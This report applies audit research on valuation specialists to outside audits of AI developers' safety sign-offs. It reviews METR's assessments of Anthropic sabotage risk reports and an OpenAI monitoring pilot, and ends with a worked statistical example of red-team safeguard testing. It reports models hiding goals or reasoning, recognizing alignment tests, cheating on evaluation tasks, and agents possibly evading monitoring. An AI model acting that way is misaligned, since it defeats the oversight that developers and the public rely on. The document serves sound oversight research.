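Emily Griffith, a former auditor who now studies auditing at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has examined how auditors work with valuation specialists. For her dissertation, *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates* (2014), she interviewed 28 partners and managers in 2012. They came from the Big Four and two other national audit firms and had nearly 17 years of experience on average. The published version, *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values* (2020), also draws on interviews with 14 valuation specialists.

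The specialists did most of the hardest work. When the auditors described who evaluated the valuation method, they named the specialist 93% of the time, and for the assumptions, 70% of the time. Auditors usually tested the underlying data and always made the final decision about the accounts. One manager said the audit team "has the ownership but not the expertise".

Griffith found that auditors tend to make specialists' work conform to their own views, and concluded that auditors use specialists to create "comfort, but not insight." Her evidence is limited because the dissertation interviews took place before the PCAOB's 2018 amendments and record only what people chose to mention. Only four of the 28 auditors said they gave specialists little discretion, but others may do the same without mentioning it.

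### Calling the specialist in late

*The Auditor-Valuation Specialist Coopetitive Alliance in the Fair Value Audit* examines how auditors and valuation specialists cooperate and compete. It reports that specialists came to distrust auditors who delayed involving them or seemed not to respect their expertise, and then responded in ways that threatened audit quality.

Bringing in a specialist late causes problems even when everyone gets along. By then, the auditor has chosen an approach, collected documents and promised a finishing date. If the specialist needs different evidence, the auditor has to go back to the company and may miss that date, so it is easier to ask the specialist to comment on what is already in the file.

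Auditors may also delay because they trust the company. All 28 of Griffith's interviewees considered the client when deciding whether to use a specialist, and they were more likely to use one if they expected the client to have trouble with the estimate. In AI work, this habit would lead auditors to check the most capable developers least. Eleven interviewees reasoned that if an estimate is so complex that the company needs an outside specialist, the auditor generally needs one too, which is an approach better suited to AI.

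Dates in the audit file can show whether a specialist was brought in too late. If the specialist's first recorded hours come after the auditor approved the plan, and the plan didn't change afterwards, the specialist probably had little influence on it. The problem is likely to be worse in AI safety because auditors may have access to a model for only a few weeks before release, and a specialist who joins in the last week can't rerun a month of tests.

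### Cutting the work to what the auditor understands

Auditors often control what passes between the specialist and the company. One partner told Griffith that he sent the client's valuation report to the specialist only after going through a few drafts himself. Another screened the specialist's questions before they reached the client, to avoid annoying the client with questions the audit team could answer. These habits save time, but they require auditors to decide which documents and questions matter in a field they don't know.

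Auditors also tended to plan the approach. One manager described choosing the inputs that had a material effect on the calculation and asking the specialist to look only at those. This works if the auditor can tell which inputs are material.

In the invented bioweapons sign-off, a generalist might ask a specialist to confirm the score of 3 out of 50 and calculate its margin of error. The generalist might leave out the instructions the testers gave the model, because they look like an administrative detail. If those instructions were poor, the specialist could answer both questions correctly and the sign-off would still be wrong.

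The knowledge gap between auditors and specialists is large even in finance. In *Auditors, Don't Underestimate Your Valuation Specialist*, Griffith recalls that even with a master's degree in finance, she "struggled to pick up bits and pieces of specialist knowledge" as an auditor. Machine learning is much further from an auditor's training than valuation is, so auditors of safety sign-offs will probably find it harder to set the right scope.

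The file's list of documents the developer gave the auditor should match its list of documents the auditor gave the specialist, but it may not. The file may also contain questions from the specialist that nobody forwarded to the developer.

### Softening the specialist's caveats

Valuation specialists often add caveats to an otherwise favorable memo, and 18 of Griffith's 28 interviewees described them. Twelve mentioned work that the specialist had left for the auditor to do, eleven mentioned recommendations to the client, and five mentioned reservations about a particular input. One reservation was about a client's forecast that growth would be 3% a year for five years and then jump to 20%. Some auditors found caveats helpful. Others thought the specialists were just trying to limit their own responsibility, and ignored or discounted the caveats.

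Twenty-four of the 28 said the audit team edits and finalizes the specialist's memo. They described clarifying the language, deleting information they considered unnecessary, and adding references to other audit work. Some of this editing is useful. One manager explained that specialists aren't used to writing for PCAOB inspectors, and that talking with them sometimes shows they meant something quite different from what they wrote.

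But auditors also edit to make the file consistent. Another manager checked that "there's nothing in that memo that contradicts other statements" in the file. An auditor who finds a contradiction can investigate it or delete the sentence, and deleting it is much quicker.

Suppose a machine learning specialist writes, "In nine of the 47 failed attempts, the model was still making progress when the time limit stopped it," and the auditor changes this to "Some attempts reached the time limit." The new sentence is still true, but it no longer gives the reader a reason to doubt the score.

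Auditors can also reach the conclusion they expected without editing anything, if the specialist's answer is vague enough. One manager gave the example of a specialist who concluded that any discount rate from 5% to 15% was reasonable. A discount rate converts future income into a present value. An asset that earns $10 million a year forever is worth $200 million at 5% and about $67 million at 15%, so a client could triple the value and stay within the range. Similarly, if a specialist on the bioweapons test says that any success rate between 1% and 17% fits the score, the auditor is free to accept the developer's figure of 6%.

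Griffith's dissertation also included an experiment in which auditors evaluated a biased estimate and the evidence about it. A specialist's caveat improved the judgment of auditors who thought the estimate's preparer was less credible. Auditors who thought the preparer was more credible discounted the caveat and judged the estimate more reasonable.

She published this research as *When do auditors use specialists' work to improve problem representations* (2018). According to a summary by Stuber, such cues helped auditors combine new information with what they already knew only when something else, such as a riskier engagement, motivated them to do so.

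These results suggest that caveats will help least when the developer has a strong reputation for safety, because the auditor will see less reason to take them seriously. The effect of reputation could be smaller in AI if auditors regard every release of a powerful model as high-risk.

A reader needs both the specialist's draft and the final memo to detect softened caveats. A note should explain what the auditor did to resolve each caveat missing from the final memo. If the file contains only the final version, the reader can ask the specialist for the draft. An audit firm can prevent most of this softening by letting auditors comment on a specialist's memo but not change it.

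### Attention to what can be counted

In *Use of high quantification evidence in fair value audits* (2017), Joe, Vandervelde and Wu tested how auditors plan their work, varying how heavily quantified a company's evidence was and the riskiness of its control environment, meaning its overall controls and management. When the evidence was heavily quantified and the control environment was risky, auditors devoted a smaller share of their planned effort to the subjective inputs, where managers have the most room to bias an estimate.

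Auditors who received an alert from the regulator telling them to concentrate on inputs open to management bias did more work overall, but they still favored inputs that were easier to check. Extra work may not help much if it is divided the same way. For example, an auditor who planned to spend 30 of 100 hours on the subjective inputs might respond to an alert by planning to spend 45 of 150 hours on them, which leaves 105 hours for things that are easier to check.

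Joe and colleagues warn that managers could use this tendency to distract auditors. In AI, auditors could be distracted without anyone intending it, because model tests produce large tables of scores. A generalist can recount 50 results, recalculate a percentage and have a definite result to put in the file. Investigating whether the developer's testers resemble real attackers may take a week and produce only a paragraph of doubts.

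This finding probably applies well to machine learning safety sign-offs, at least when generalists review them. Machine learning specialists may be less impressed by a table of scores, but the experiment tested only auditors.

A reader can compare the hours and pages spent on each assumption with how much that assumption could change the conclusion. Twenty pages of recalculated scores and only two sentences about attackers would be a bad sign. Since the reminder didn't work, auditors may do better to reserve hours for the subjective assumptions in the audit plan, before anyone opens the logs.

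### What PCAOB inspectors found

In February 2025 the PCAOB's inspection staff listed five examples of deficiencies they had seen in audits involving specialists, but did not say how common each one was. For each one, the table adds an equivalent for a safety sign-off and a sign that a reader could look for.

| What inspectors found | Equivalent in a sign-off audit | Sign in the audit file |
|---|---|---|
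| The auditor's risk assessment ignored available information that conflicted with it or with the company's specialist | The auditor accepts that the safeguards work, although the developer has published reports of people getting around them | The auditor cites nothing from outside the developer's review file |
| The auditor identified a risk in an estimate made with a company specialist's help but did not test it properly | The audit plan warns of weak elicitation, but nobody examines a failed attempt | A risk in the plan has no test beside it |
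| The auditor put the company specialist's report in the file and did nothing to evaluate it | The auditor files the developer's risk report and cites it as evidence | The file has the report but no questions, calculations or notes about it |
| The auditor lacked the skill for an area and did not involve a specialist | A generalist decides that the test tasks represent real steps toward a weapon | Only generalists signed a technical conclusion |
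| The auditor checked the financial data but not important non-financial data | The auditor checks approvals and computing bills but not the task files, scoring rules or records of what the model did | The auditor marked the bills as checked, but not the technical records |

An auditor who files a specialist's report without evaluating it may think the goal was only to hire or cite an expert. Boritz, Kochetova and colleagues interviewed 12 auditors and 22 specialists in tax, IT, valuation and forensic accounting from six firms for *Auditors' and Specialists' Views About the Use of Specialists During an Audit* (2020). They report that regulation pressures auditors to use specialists, and that both groups find it hard to combine their work. The Illinois law could create similar pressure, because it makes access to technical expertise part of an auditor's competence. An auditor could meet that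 requirement by contracting with a good specialist and still barely read the specialist's report.

Auditors also rely on their own specialists without much checking. Ten of Griffith's interviewees described using a specialist's work without extensive review, in some cases because the audit team lacked the expertise to review it. This seems to conflict with her finding that auditors reshape specialists' work. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, point out the same conflict in the wider research, where some studies find that auditors rely on specialists too much and others find that auditors ignore them. One auditor could easily do both, by accepting a specialist's favorable conclusion without question and discounting its caveats.

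**Some auditors left non-financial data untested.** The PCAOB's examples are the geological and engineering data behind an estimate of oil reserves and the employee records behind a pension calculation. Suppose a company's records omit 5% of its employees, who are much like the rest. An actuary could do every calculation correctly and still produce a pension obligation about 5% too low. The auditors in these cases had checked the financial data and learned about the specialist's assumptions and methods, so their files may have looked fairly thorough.

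This deficiency is likely to be more serious in AI, because nearly all the evidence behind a safety sign-off is non-financial. An auditor who starts with familiar records, such as dates, approvals and invoices, could do a lot of careful work without opening any record of what the model did.

### The good practices

The PCAOB's staff also described things that some firms do well. They believe that using specialists can improve audits, but they give no measurements of how much each practice helps. Some firms:

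- involve their specialists from the first assessment of risk through to the report;
- list every assumption and method, and record how risky each one is;
- meet with the specialist to agree who is responsible for what;
- send the company's specialist a questionnaire about qualifications and ties to the company;
- make a table that compares the company specialist's assumptions and findings with other information, and investigate the differences.

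The comparison table would be easy to adapt to a safety sign-off. Each row would hold one claim, such as "outside users will not get past the safeguards." The columns would show what the developer's experts concluded, what its abuse team has recorded, what outside evaluators have published, and what the developer said about its previous model. A generalist could build most of the table and would then know which contradictions to take to a specialist. The table wouldn't reveal an error that every source shares.

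The staff also suggest questions for a company's audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit. Two would suit the board committee that the White House Accord calls for. One is what significant judgments the auditor's specialist challenged, and what happened as a result. The other is whether the auditor's specialist and the company's specialist differed significantly in method or results, and how the auditor dealt with the difference. If the auditor softened a caveat from its specialist, the board could still learn the specialist's original view by asking directly, especially if the specialist is in the room.

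### Whether specialists make audits better

*Auditors' Use of In-House Specialists* (Zimmerman, Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, 2023) studies specialists employed by audit firms, using PCAOB inspection data from 2006 to 2018. In an earlier summary of this research, *The determinants and consequences of auditors' use of in-house specialists*, co-author Minutti-Meza reports that the share of audits using specialists at firms in global networks rose from 50% to 90% over the period.

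Audits that used specialists more had more process deficiencies, which are failures in how the auditor did the work. They did not have more restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. A second measure of the accounts' quality also showed no association with the use of specialists.

Firms use more specialists on large companies with complex estimates, and those audits offer more opportunities for mistakes, so the extra deficiencies don't show that specialists make audits worse. Passing work between auditors and specialists may also create mistakes, as Griffith's interviews suggest. The restatement result is reassuring but limited, because a company restates its accounts only if somebody finds the error.

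Some evidence suggests that specialists affect what companies report. Greater use of specialists was associated with more goodwill impairments, which are write-downs a company records when a business it bought is worth less than the value in its accounts. But the cause could run the other way, since an auditor who expects a write-down has good reason to call in a specialist.

Zimmerman and colleagues also found that audits with more specialist involvement were less profitable, so audit firms have a financial reason to limit specialists' hours. Safety auditors would have the same incentive, particularly if specialists remain scarce and expensive. Specialists seemed more effective when the company's board had accounting expertise. By analogy, a developer's board might get more from a safety audit if some of its members understand machine learning.

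AI has no good equivalent of a restatement, so a study like this one would be hard to repeat for safety audits. It would be easier if developers recorded every later discovery that contradicted a sign-off.

### What changed after the 2018 amendments

The PCAOB's *Interim Analysis Report* (2022) examined the first effects of the amended rules on specialists and of new rules on estimates that took effect at the same time. Staff surveyed 17 US audit firms and interviewed 31 partners at those firms, 12 audit committee chairs and nine company finance officials. They chose firms that the rules were likely to affect most.

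About a third of the firms said the new rules had improved their auditing. The others saw little effect, generally because they thought they already worked that way. Most of the partners estimated that the rules added less than 1% to total audit hours, and none reported raising fees because of them. Those who noticed an effect from the rules on specialists most often reported better communication with specialists and better records of their work.

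The staff also compared inspection data from before and after the change:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Chance that an audit used a specialist employed by the audit firm | Up 4.8 percentage points |
| Chance that an audit used the work of the company's specialist | Up 10.5 percentage points |
| Chance that an audit used an outside specialist hired by the auditor | No statistically significant change |
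| Hours that employed specialists spent on each audit that used them | No statistically significant change |
| Share of those hours spent in the preliminary phase | Up 2.3 percentage points |

Smaller firms accounted for most of the first two increases. The staff caution that they can't say the amendments caused any of these changes, because other rules changed at about the same time and the pandemic disrupted companies and audits.

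The shift toward earlier work is in the right direction but small. Of every 100 hours specialists spend on an audit, about two more now go to the preliminary phase. The rise in the use of company specialists is harder to interpret. Auditors may be relying more on the people whose conclusions they are supposed to check, or they may be recording this reliance more carefully because the rules require more documentation.

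The report contains no figures on whether auditors still edit specialists' memos. The amended rules, like the old ones, leave the final conclusion to the auditor, so auditors still have a reason to want a file without contradictions. The PCAOB has said that some effects may take several years to appear and that it is still considering when to do any fuller review.

Four of the smaller firms in the survey also said that they and their clients had trouble finding specialists. They mostly blamed the pandemic and a wave of mergers, not the new rules. In AI safety, few people are qualified in the first place, so requiring auditors to use more specialists, and to involve them earlier, may have less effect than it would in valuation, where there are thousands of qualified specialists.

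## What outside reviews of AI developers' safety conclusions have found

No regulator inspects audits of AI safety sign-offs, so the closest equivalent to the PCAOB's inspection findings is a handful of reviews that AI developers arranged themselves. METR took part in all the main ones at the developers' invitation, and most of them concern Anthropic.

### Anthropic's first risk report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, and contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's safety policy, and released it with an internal review and an external one by METR.

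The three main claims about Claude Opus 4 were that it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes work done from 20 August to 26 October. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and samples of test data. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. The only interview it completed before publication revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

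One item on the checklist shows why a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind an answer. Developers check a model's written reasoning for bad intentions, but a model can learn to leave them out if training penalizes it for writing them down. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer was probably an honest mistake, and a generalist auditor could have exposed it by asking how Anthropic knew.

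An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, some of them new. By METR's definition, a significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the report's key conclusion. The three that remained were:

- the model might hide bad goals without ever reasoning about them in words;
- it might recognize alignment tests;
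- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

### A more capable model and a shorter review

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had three weeks from receiving the report to submit their finished review to Anthropic. They asked more than two dozen questions and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though they raised two major objections to the evidence.

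METR objected that Opus 4.6 could probably tell that many of Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial. METR also knew of mild misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. For example, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it had not searched for cheating in exactly the same way for both models. METR was "Uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

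The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on a small staff survey, which METR examined more closely in its next review.

Anthropic also told METR privately that one of Anthropic's tests had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. An auditor should make both adjustments when a developer corrects an error and the correction favors the developer.

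METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable evidence in March, but nobody had it when Anthropic decided to release the model, so METR's agreement supports that decision less strongly than it first appears. An auditor who reviews a sign-off before release won't have this kind of evidence either.

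After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed two significant and six minor issues in an updated version of its review. METR (2026) published both versions and recommends the earlier one, which covers the report as METR first received it. Auditors should also prefer the earlier version, because a corrected report shows less about how well the developer's experts reason without help.

### A survey of 16 employees

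Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered the danger that a model could automate research and development, in AI or another risky field. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low. Its main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

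For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR obtained the employee questionnaire. The most skeptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 49% would have ticked the same box. The questionnaire's title and wording also hinted at the answer the company expected.

Five of the 16 had at first given answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but didn't follow up in the same way with the employees who had given the reassuring answer, so the procedure could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

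METR (2026) wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it "would likely disagree" that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion anyway because its own tests supported it, as did months of public use without credible reports of such automation.

Anthropic was probably right, but had not shown it. An auditor would have to treat such a sign-off as unsupported until someone added the outside evidence to the file. A generalist could have found most of the survey's faults by reading the questions and counting the answers, but it took a specialist to know that better evidence existed elsewhere and to judge whether it was enough.

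### The disagreement over Anthropic's pace

METR made its sharpest public criticism on 5 November 2026, when it released two reports on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

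METR spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's data and also interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.9 times. This was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published because METR included unreleased models. The two figures are fairly close, given METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the index.

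The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also had informal polls in which employees said the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. In the spring, METR had doubted a staff survey that made the risk look low. Applying the same skepticism to polls that made the acceleration look enormous is a good sign of objectivity.

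Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, the internal data changed the reviewers' minds. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. This is her own reading of the policy and her colleagues' report. If she is right, the disagreement is about substance as well as presentation.

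Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so METR admits that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions and that many of them matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stands relative to its safety policy.

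### Redactions, vetoes and ties

Anthropic redacted much less from the two sabotage reports. METR judged those redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, how they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. In the 2025 report, the only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned the computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between models. METR asked Anthropic to summarize this information, and Anthropic added some detail.

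The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. METR thought disclosing the redacted text would not have helped the public much, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 report and the automated research section. METR wants to limit this right to redactions in future. Similarly, in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve a post by METR (2026) about tests of the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

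METR's ties to developers go beyond free computing. NPR reported that METR works in a shared research center that also hosts some AI company staff, and that it disclosed in one report that people directly involved in the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict of interest policy.

Sometimes readers have only the developer's account of an outside evaluator's work. In the system card for its Mythos 5 model, Anthropic wrote that the model remained well below its human engineers at AI research, and that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion." Readers can't tell from that sentence whether METR examined the conclusion or ran a test that happened not to contradict it.

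### Testing the safeguards directly

In two other exercises, researchers tried to defeat a developer's safeguards instead of reviewing a written argument. In early 2026 David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents. METR (2026) says he found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Anthropic had patched some of the weaknesses by the time METR published its account in March.

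METR and Redwood Research ran their pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August and published a short summary on 22 October. Each organization sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to CNA.

METR examined how much of its agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could avoid monitoring, and found several new weaknesses. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that only 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents using OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The rest was outside the system, and a monitor may also miss problems in the traffic it covers.

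The public can't tell how serious the weaknesses were, because the full 61-page report went only to OpenAI, and the evaluators had not verified OpenAI's fixes. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators said the pilot was not meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent. Unlike METR's review at Anthropic, the summary doesn't compare the findings with a written conclusion from the developer, so readers can't tell whether the findings contradicted a sign-off.

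The newer embedded assessments seem to have produced no public reports by the start of December 2026, when OpenAI's four agreements were only about two weeks old. According to thezvi, METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on another test of the monitoring system. That test could show whether the fixes worked.

Time may limit what some outside evaluators can find. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra before release, after agreeing to five. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

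### The cases compared

The payment column leaves out the free model access that developers give METR.

| What METR examined | Invited by | Access | Time | Payment to METR | Conclusion | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, Opus 4 and 4.1 (published October 2025) | Anthropic | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Nearly ten weeks | None | Agreed that risk was low | Investigated training pressure again and revised the report |
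| Sabotage risk, Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Anthropic | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Three weeks | None | Agreed, with two major objections to the evidence | Revised the report, which resolved eight issues |
| Agent monitoring and security (March 2026) | Anthropic | Internal systems and staff | Three weeks, one person | None | New weaknesses, none fatal to the main claims | Patched some |
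| Automated research, Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | Anthropic | Supporting document, survey questions, answers to questions | About seven weeks | None | Agreed that risk was very low, but called the evidence inadequate | METR expected it to correct its account of the survey |
| August risk report and pace of development (November 2026) | Anthropic | Public and private reports, data on unreleased models, staff interviews | About 11 weeks for the data | None | Public report understated the acceleration | Promised its own analysis |
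| Agent monitoring, with Redwood (October 2026) | OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Three weeks, one person from each | None | New weaknesses | Says it patched those affecting production safeguards |

### Whether the reviewers reached the conclusion itself

In its first three reviews of Anthropic's written arguments, METR judged both whether the risk was low and how clearly Anthropic had made its case. But it didn't repeat most of Anthropic's work. For instance, it had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power. METR combined Anthropic's data with its own tests and with what had happened since release, which is close to what the PCAOB expects of an auditor evaluating a company's specialist.

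METR also graded individual claims in these three reviews. Counting the pilot review, the earlier Opus 4.6 review and the updated version of the automated research review, it graded 36 claims. It agreed with 27, mostly agreed with 7, was uncertain about 2 and rejected none.

METR criticized the reasoning much more often. It found a significant problem with the analysis behind 3 of 16 claims in the pilot report, 8 of 15 in the Opus 4.6 report and 3 of 5 in the section on automated research. Anthropic had revised the pilot report before METR graded it, so this comparison exaggerates the decline in quality. Some decline was still likely, because it was easy to argue that Opus 4 was too weak to do much harm, but developers need better evidence to say this about each new model.

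An auditor who read only METR's final conclusions would have missed nearly all of this. The grades for reasoning are more useful in a sign-off audit than the final "agree", because the auditor has to decide whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion.

### Why the cases give no error rate

These reviews can't establish how often developers' sign-offs are wrong. METR did not reject the overall conclusion in any of the first three written reviews. But even if Anthropic's three conclusions were a random sample and METR never made a mistake, zero errors in three would be consistent with an error rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/3)).

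The reviews were not a random sample, because Anthropic chose to invite METR. A developer that expects a bad review can choose not to ask for one. If developers made 50 sign-offs, 10 of them unsound, and invited reviewers to examine 10 of the sound ones, the reviewers would find no errors despite a true rate of 20%. Developers could also hide failures by using a right to veto publication, though there is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has done so.

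METR also conducted all three reviews, which cover the same developer, and two of them concern the same model. If METR tends to overlook a certain kind of problem, it could have missed it in all three.

To estimate an error rate, someone other than the developer would have to choose which sign-offs to review, and the reviewers would have to publish every result. The yearly audits in Illinois will cover every large developer, including those that would not have invited METR. But these are compliance audits, and many may not test whether a safety conclusion was sound.

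## A worked example: one release sign-off audited step by step

This example uses an invented AI developer, Tarnbrook, and invented people and test results. Tarnbrook plans to release a model in four weeks. The model has a safeguard meant to block a certain kind of dangerous request, and the head of safeguards has signed this statement: "The safeguard fails in under 1% of expert attempts to defeat it."

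Her evidence is a test in which six hired testers made ten attempts each. An attempt counted as a failure if it got an answer the safeguard should have blocked, and an automatic grader recorded no failures. Tarnbrook's board has asked an outside audit firm whether it can rely on the statement. The auditor in charge doesn't know machine learning and has chosen to follow the PCAOB's rules on specialists, although they aren't mandatory for this audit.

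### Pinning down the claim

The auditor first asks how many times Tarnbrook ran the test. If the safeguard failed 3% of the time, a batch of 60 attempts would still have a 16% chance of having no failures (0.97⁶⁰). A company that ran four batches would have a 50% chance of getting at least one clean batch to show an auditor. The log and the testers' invoices both show only one batch.

The statement also doesn't define "expert". The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state their assumptions and which attackers a safeguard must stop. When the auditor asks, the head of safeguards writes that she meant a skilled person working alone for up to two hours with no inside knowledge of the safeguard, which is a much narrower claim than most readers would take from "expert attempts".

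### What 60 clean attempts support

If a safeguard fails at rate p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, there would be no failures in 60 attempts 55% of the time. A safeguard that narrowly missed Tarnbrook's standard would therefore pass this test more often than not.

The auditor can work out the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result:

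(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 clean attempts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.9%. To bring the limit below 1%, Tarnbrook would need 299 clean attempts, because ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 is about 298.1.

A generalist can check these figures without a statistician. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons who report no complications a simple rule of dividing 3 by the number of patients, which here gives 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. Auditors also have a printed table for testing a company's controls, McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from an AICPA audit guide. It gives 4.9% for no errors in 60 items.

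Sixty items is a respectable sample for an ordinary control, such as managers' approval of invoices. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, suggests that an auditor who wants a lot of assurance from a sample might tolerate an error rate of 5% or less, and 59 items without an error are enough to meet a 5% standard. But Tarnbrook has claimed a rate one-fifth as high.

The limit doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 4.9%, because that chance also depends on what people knew before the test. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue for using such knowledge. They say that deliberately cautious upper limits can backfire in later calculations, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative." This is good advice for Tarnbrook's own risk team, but it is less useful to the auditor, because nearly all the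 earlier knowledge about this safeguard comes from the people whose claim is under audit.

### Whether the grader would notice a failure

The upper limit accounts only for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every item and still miss errors, and so can an automatic grader.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring a grader's accuracy on cases that people have already labeled. Tarnbrook had done this with 50 known failures, and the grader caught 40, or 80%. If the safeguard fails at rate p, the grader will record failures at a rate of only 0.8p, so the upper limit for the true rate rises to 4.9% ÷ 0.8, or about 6.1%.

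The 80% is an estimate from a small sample. The grader missed 10 of 50 failures, which gives an upper 95% limit of 31.6% for its miss rate. It may therefore catch as few as 68.4% of failures, which would raise the limit for the safeguard to about 7.1%. Because that figure combines two 95% limits, the auditor can be only 90% confident that both hold.

Some graders can hardly record a failure. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's food-ordering agent, whose automatic check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The language model that scored the conversations often described such problems in its notes, but the final check did not use its scores and depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. This is one product at one company, but the auditor can easily rule out the same fault here. Tarnbrook has 40 failures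 that the grader caught, and the auditor can ask to see one and follow it into the final report.

### What counts as an attempt

The formula also assumes the attempts are independent. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who makes a hundred tries, each building on the last, has run one trial. If Tarnbrook's testers each spent their ten attempts refining a single idea, the sample size is 6, not 60.

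The truth is probably in between, because one person's attempts tend to be similar. The formula that discounts a panel of judges for overlapping errors also applies here. With ten attempts per person and a correlation of 0.1, the 60 attempts count as about 32 independent ones (60 ÷ 1.9). Kaur cautions that an upper limit calculated from this smaller number is only approximate.

| Assumption about the 60 clean attempts | Calculation | Upper limit |
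|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, perfect grader | 1 − 0.05^(1/60) | 4.9% |
| Grader catches 80% of failures | 4.87% ÷ 0.8 | 6.1% |
| Grader catches 68.4% of failures | 4.87% ÷ 0.684 | 7.1% |
| Perfect grader, correlation of 0.1 within each tester's attempts | 1 − 0.05^(1/32) | About 9% |
| Perfect grader, one continuous effort per tester | 1 − 0.05^(1/6) | 39% |

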